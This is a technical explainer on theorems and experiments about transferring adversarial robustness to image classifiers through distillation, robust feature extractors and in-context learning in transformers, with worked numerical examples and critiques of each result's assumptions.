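A certificate covers only one trained network, so each student needs its own. A theorem about the transfer method could guarantee robustness before the student is trained. Several papers prove such theorems. Most assume conditions that real networks don't meet or give bounds too loose to guarantee anything, but their proofs help explain when robustness transfers.

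### A perfect student of a robust teacher

KDIGA, the method of Shao and colleagues, trains a student to match a teacher's outputs and input gradients on clean images. Their first proposition is that a perfect student is at least as robust as its teacher. It has three conditions:

- The teacher keeps its answer on every training image under any change within the budget ε.
- The student's training loss is exactly zero on all those images.
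- Both networks are linear within the budget around each image.

The idea of the proof is that two linear functions with the same value and the same slope at a point are the same function. Let G(x) hold the gradient of every logit at the image x. If student S and teacher T agree on both the logits and G, then for any allowed change δ

$$S(x+\delta)=S(x)+G_S(x)^{\top}\delta=T(x)+G_T(x)^{\top}\delta=T(x+\delta)$$

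The student therefore gives the same answer as the teacher for every perturbation within the budget. Matching outputs alone does not constrain the slopes, which is why the student in the earlier linear example was fragile.

The proof has a gap, however. KDIGA doesn't match the gradient of every logit. It matches the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is a weighted sum of them:

$$\nabla_x \ell=\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbb 1[k=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

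Here $p_k$ is the probability of class k and $z_k$ is its logit. Shao and colleagues assume that matching the sum means matching every term. This assumption is harmless with two classes, because the sum determines the gradient of the difference between the two logits. But with three or more classes, errors in individual terms can cancel, so the sum can match even when the terms don't.

Suppose both networks give three classes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the first class is correct. The loss gradient is then the sum of the three logit gradients, weighted by −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that the teacher's logits stay constant around the image, while the student's second logit rises by 100 per unit of one pixel value and its third falls by 100. The student's two changes cancel in the sum, so its loss gradient is zero, the same as the teacher's. But raising that pixel value by 0.03,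 slightly less than 8/255, lifts the student's second logit by 3. The first logit was ahead by only about 2.1, so the student changes its answer while the teacher keeps the correct one.

The zero-loss condition makes this worse, because KDIGA's loss includes the cross-entropy on the true label, which reaches zero only when the true class has a probability of 100%. Every weight in the sum is then zero, so matching the gradients does not constrain the slopes. The argument would work for a method that matched the gradients of all the logits, but that takes about one backward pass per class, or a thousand for each ImageNet image.

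Local linearity is also a strong assumption, because although networks with ReLU activations are piecewise linear, a piece can be much smaller than the perturbation budget. The proposition covers only training images, so a student that matches its teacher's values and slopes at 50,000 points can still behave differently at a new one. In the experiments, KDIGA students kept most of their teacher's robustness only at very small budgets.

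### A bound for imperfect students

A second proposition needs none of these conditions and applies to any student and any image. For a network f, let $\gamma_f$ be the largest gap within the budget between the loss and its straight-line approximation:

$$\gamma_f=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\ell(f(x),y)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big|$$

With $J_S$ and $J_T$ as the input gradients of the two losses, every allowed change satisfies

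$$\big|\ell(S(x+\delta),y)-\ell(T(x+\delta),y)\big|\le\gamma_S+\gamma_T+\ell(S(x),y)+\ell(T(x),y)+\varepsilon\,\|J_S-J_T\|$$

To prove it, replace each loss under attack with its straight-line approximation, which costs at most $\gamma_S+\gamma_T$. The two lines can then differ only in their starting points, which the clean losses limit, and in their slopes. (The norm of the gradient mismatch has to suit the attack. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of absolute values.)

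The bound also holds for test images, so Shao and colleagues could measure its terms on 1,000 of them from CIFAR-10. The teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, and the student was a MobileNetV2.

| How the student trained | Nonlinearity at 8/255 | Clean loss | Gradient mismatch (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.69 | 0.36 | 4.10 |
| Output matching on clean images | 10.29 | 0.22 | 1.96 |
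| KDIGA | 4.91 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| ARD | 3.03 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| ARD with gradient alignment on attacked images | 2.44 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

For the KDIGA student, the bound is too loose to guarantee any robustness. An attack at 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so the mismatch can contribute up to about 1.02. Adding the nonlinearity and the clean loss brings the total to 6.2, before counting the teacher's two terms. Assigning equal probability to each of ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the bound would allow a student that fails on every attacked image.

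The measurements are more useful for diagnosis. Among the students, robust accuracy rises as nonlinearity falls. The students' nonlinearity also accounts for about four fifths of the 6.2, so closer gradient matching would tighten the bound only slightly.

### From training images to test images

Awais and colleagues prove a bound on robust error for new images in the paper that introduced MixACM. Let n be the number of training images and τ a temperature. With high probability,

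$$\text{robust test error}\;\le\;2\tilde L(S)+\frac{8}{\tau}\tilde D(S,T)+4R_T+\text{terms that shrink as } n \text{ grows}$$

The first term, $\tilde L$, measures the student's failure under attack. It is the average, over the training images, of one minus the softened probability of the true class under the worst change to each image. $\tilde D$ is the distance between the student's outputs and those of the closest classifier built on the teacher's features, also under the worst changes. $R_T$ is the Rademacher complexity of such classifiers under attack, a measure of how well they could fit random labels.

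Classical bounds on test error depend on the complexity of everything the student's architecture can represent, which is usually so large that the bound exceeds 100%. The proof instead uses the complexity of only the classifiers built on the teacher's features, a much smaller family. If the student stays close to one member of that family under attack, its test error can't be much worse than that member's.

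The bound can still easily be too loose to guarantee anything. At τ = 1, an average distance of only 0.125 between the outputs makes the second term 1, which is 100% error. Raising τ to 10 shrinks that term but softens the probabilities. A true class that leads nine others by 10 logits then gets a probability of only 23%, so the first term alone is about 1.5. Such bounds also normally require the family of classifiers to be fixed before the training images are sampled, and MixACM's CIFAR-10 teachers had probably trained on the same images as the students.

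A small student may also be unable to stay close to the teacher's features, which would fit MixACM's poor results with very small students.

Computing the bound's $\tilde L$ and $\tilde D$ also requires attacking the student, which MixACM is meant to avoid. A second theorem therefore bounds the loss under attack by the loss on mixup images, the blends of two pictures that MixACM trains on. The theorem holds for both true labels and labels supplied by the teacher. It covers two-class problems with a logistic loss, where the teacher and student are fully connected networks with the same structure. It must also restrict the attack in some way, because a larger budget raises the loss under attack without changing the mixup loss.

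The main experiments used convolutional networks and ten or more classes, although the students shared the teachers' architectural design, including the activation function. Neither theorem includes the channel-matching loss that gave MixACM most of its robustness. But removing mixup did lower accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, from 56.65% to 49.53%.

### Linear classifiers on robust features

When the task changes, the student can't copy the teacher's class scores, so a guarantee has to start from the features. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that the robustness of a feature extractor limits how much a linear classifier on top of it can lose under attack. Their adversarial sensitivity score measures how far an attacker can move the features g(x), averaged over n images:

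$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

Computing it requires no labels. Let $W_k$ be the weights that the classifier gives to class k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the logit of that class can change by at most $\|W_k\|_2$ times the distance the features move. Cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any logit, with the true class falling while the others rise. Together these give

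$$\text{average loss under attack}-\text{average clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_k\|W_k\|_2\;A$$

For a robust CIFAR-100 network with a linear probe for CIFAR-10, the features moved by 0.98 on average and the longest weight vector had length 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74, so the bound holds but is about twelve times too large, partly because it assumes that the features move in exactly the direction that hurts the classifier most. The bound still suggests keeping the weights small. With a penalty on their size, the longest vector shrank to 2.1 and the measured rise fell to 0.46.

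This inequality holds for any set of images, including test images. To extend it to the average over all possible images, Nern and colleagues add a term for sampling error, which requires a cap on the loss and a sample drawn independently of the network. With a cap of 10 and 10,000 fresh images, that term would be about 0.14 at 95% confidence.

They also prove a criterion for single images. A change can't alter the predicted class y if

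$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

If the highest logit exceeds the second-highest by 3 and their weight vectors are 2 apart, the features must move by at least 1.5 for the second logit to equal the first. Nern and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes), using ℓ∞ attacks.

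| Source and target | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
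| ImageNet to Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the criterion withstood the attack, but many robust images didn't meet it. Nern and colleagues estimated the feature movement with an attack, which can miss the worst change, so the result isn't a certificate. Bounding that movement with a verifier would make the result a certificate.

A high score is a useful early warning that robustness may be lost. The ImageNet network scored 1.27 on its own images and 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where it lost most of its robustness. Scores are comparable only within one network, because multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the weights by ten makes the score ten times larger without changing any answer. The evidence is also limited to six transfers.

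Both theorems assume frozen features. If later training changes the features, the inequalities still hold for the finished network, but the score measured beforehand no longer applies. Full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10 raised its score from 0.98 to 8.93 and cut robust accuracy to 3.9%. Fine-tuning the ImageNet network for Fashion-MNIST lowered its score from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%.

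### Why a confident teacher can cause failure

Lee and Chung prove that distillation from a robust teacher can fail even when the student learns a robust feature. Their theorem concerns artificial two-class data in which each picture X consists of P patches of d numbers. One patch carries a signal and the others contain random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. In most pictures the signal is αyu, where α is its strength, y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed direction. In a few pictures it is αyv, where v is perpendicular to u. Both signals are stronger than the attack, so both are robust features.

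The student is a two-layer network with m filters $w_r$, whose activation functions amount to taking a cube:

$$S(X)=\sum_{r=1}^m\sum_{p=1}^P (w_r\cdot x_p)^3$$

Lee and Chung keep every one of the student's filters perpendicular to v throughout training, so the student cannot detect the signal in the few v-pictures, just as a small network might miss a feature that only a large one can represent. They compare two robust teachers that are both confident on the u-pictures. On the v-pictures, one teacher is confident and the other gives each class a probability of 50%.

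With either teacher, the student learns u first. Each filter's response is cubed, so its gradient grows with the square of the response, and the filter that starts out best aligned with u grows fastest. Once the student classifies the u-pictures confidently, they produce almost no gradient, and further learning depends on the v-pictures.

On a v-picture the student can see only noise, so its output starts near zero and its probability for the true class near 50%. If the teacher gives that class a probability q, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's output in favour of the true class is

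$$\sigma\big(y\,S(X)\big)-q$$

where σ turns the output into a probability. With the confident teacher, q is almost 1 and the derivative is about −0.5, so each step pushes the student to become more confident. The only way to do that is to align its filters with the noise in that particular picture, and eventually it memorises the noise. With the uncertain teacher, the derivative is about zero. If the student drifts to 55%, the derivative becomes +0.05 and pushes it back.

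Memorised noise has little effect on a new clean picture, because random high-dimensional patterns are almost perpendicular. If d = 10,000 and a filter responds to its memorised patch with strength 1, it responds to a fresh noise patch with strength about 0.01. But an attacker can add the memorised pattern deliberately. An ℓ∞ attack can shift the response by about $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma_n$, and the theorem assumes that ε is larger than $\sigma_n$. The network applies the same filters to every patch, so the attacker can add the pattern across the picture and overpower the signal.

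The theorem shows that, on new pictures that all contain u, the robust error of the uncertain teacher's student tends to zero as the problem grows, while that of the confident teacher's student is at least about one half. Ordinary adversarial training succeeds without v-pictures, but when they are present its robust error is also at least about one half, because a true label is a completely confident target.

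Some of the formal conditions are far from practice. The number of dimensions, d, must be at least of the order of the square of the number of training pictures. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, that would be 2.5 billion, but each picture has only 3,072 numbers. The number of v-pictures can grow only with the logarithm of d, whereas Lee and Chung counted thousands of unlearnable pictures for small networks. The confident teacher's logit margins must grow at least in proportion to d. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher covers only a limited training time, though one long enough for the confident teacher's student to memorise noise.

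The blindness to v is also an assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain why a small network would fail to represent a feature. Another simplification may contribute to the failure, because attacks can change only the signal patch during training but every patch at test time. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under such mild training attacks must come from the teacher's labels. But attacks on the noise patches would also have made memorised noise less useful during training. Real networks overfit even when training attacks can change every pixel, so this restriction can't be the whole explanation.

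Simulations under the theorem's conditions matched its prediction. As the share of v-pictures grew, the confident teacher's student reached 100% robust accuracy in training, but its robust test accuracy collapsed. The uncertain teacher's student stayed robust. The best evidence that real networks behave similarly comes from the CIFAR-10 experiments on unlearnable pictures and teacher choice.

### Robustness from clean examples in a prompt

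A transformer can sometimes infer a rule from labelled examples in its prompt and apply it to an unlabelled one, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. If adversarial training on many tasks taught a transformer to infer robust rules, its users would need only clean examples for a new task. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, proved a first version of this for a single-layer linear transformer, which omits the softmax step of a normal one.

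Each of their training tasks has one feature equal to the label and many that are only weakly related to it. The strong feature differs from task to task, so no fixed linear classifier is robust on all of them. The attacker changes only the unlabelled example. For this set-up, Kumano and colleagues worked out the best possible weights. After ordinary training, the transformer adds up all the features equally. After adversarial training, it gives feature j a weight equal to the average, over the examples in the prompt, of

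$$x_j\Big(y+\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

This is large for features that vary strongly with the label.

Suppose one feature equals the label and 99 others each average 0.05 times the label. For class +1, adding them with equal weights gives an average of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. An attacker who lowers each feature by ε removes 100ε, which reverses the answer once ε passes 0.06. If the first feature has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.05, the average output is about 1.25 and the attack removes 5.95ε, so the attacker needs ε of about 0.21. In a test on this kind of data at ε = 0.15, the ordinary transformer had 0% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 100%.

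More generally, let strong features have size α and weak ones size β. At a budget of about β, the ordinary transformer becomes vulnerable when weak features outnumber strong ones by a factor of roughly α/β, while the other transformer stays robust up to a factor of about (α/β)², ignoring constants. With α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, these factors are 20 and 400. If there are far too many weak features, the best single-layer solution under strong attacks is to output zero for everything. Yet taking the sign of the largest feature is a simple robust rule for the training tasks, so the failure comes from the limits of a single layer. The proof covers only the average margin under attack, and a positive average doesn't guarantee that most answers are right.

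Kumano's follow-up, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, removes some of these limits. It covers transformers with several layers and bounds the robust error itself. The examples in each task have the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

where U is a random rotation that changes from task to task, while the mean μ and covariance Σ stay the same. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget ρ smaller than the length of μ. The best robust classifier for a task is linear, with weights Uw, where

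$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\|w\|_2=\rho$$

Here τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget, which reduces the classifier's reliance on weak features with little noise.

In an example with two features, the means are 1 and 0.3 and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Without an attack, τ = 0 and the best weights are (1, 30), so the classifier relies mainly on the weak but consistent second feature. It is 99.9% accurate on clean inputs. An attack with budget 0.58 cuts this to about 1%. That budget corresponds to τ = 1, for which the best weights are about (0.50, 0.30). They give 69% accuracy under this attack, the highest any classifier can reach, but only 88% on clean inputs.

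A transformer can build such weights layer by layer. With L layers, it can combine the vectors μ, Σμ and so on up to $\Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem of linear algebra, the best w is a combination of the first r of these, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ has a component. In the example r = 2, and w ≈ 0.995μ − 0.495Σμ. Having at least r layers is therefore enough. The theorem then bounds how far the robust error of an adversarially trained transformer exceeds the lowest possible error, given T training tasks and N examples in the prompt:

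$$\text{excess robust error}\;\lesssim\;\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

Ordinary training doesn't reach the lowest robust error when r is 2 or more, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

The bound assumes that training finds the best weights within a fixed size limit. Kumano proves that a continuous form of gradient descent reaches the optimum only for two layers and r of at most 2, with one weight matrix left to train. The new tasks are also quite similar to the old ones, since they share μ and Σ and differ only by a rotation.

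Both papers include tests on pairs of classes from real image datasets. The six-layer transformers had normal softmax attention and were tested on classes absent from training. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Transformer and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer, MNIST | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| One linear layer, Fashion-MNIST | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
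| One linear layer, CIFAR-10 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
| Six softmax layers, Tiny-ImageNet | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Six softmax layers, Caltech-256 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

Adversarial training helped every time, but a classifier that always predicts the same class would get about 50% accuracy on a balanced two-class task under any attack. Compared with that baseline, the CIFAR-10 result is poor and the Tiny-ImageNet result is barely better.

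The follow-up identifies two obstacles to robust models of this kind, both also identified in the single-layer paper. One is the loss of clean accuracy, which persists even with unlimited data. The other is that robust predictions need more examples in the prompt. To come equally close to the lowest possible error, ordinary prediction can need only one example, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with √d, as in Schmidt and colleagues' earlier result for training data. With d = 10,000, robust prediction would need on the order of 100 examples.

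The guarantees also assume that nobody tampers with the examples in the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* finds that an attacker who does so can force both linear and GPT-2-style transformers to give an output of the attacker's choice. Adversarial training against these attacks made the transformers much harder to manipulate.
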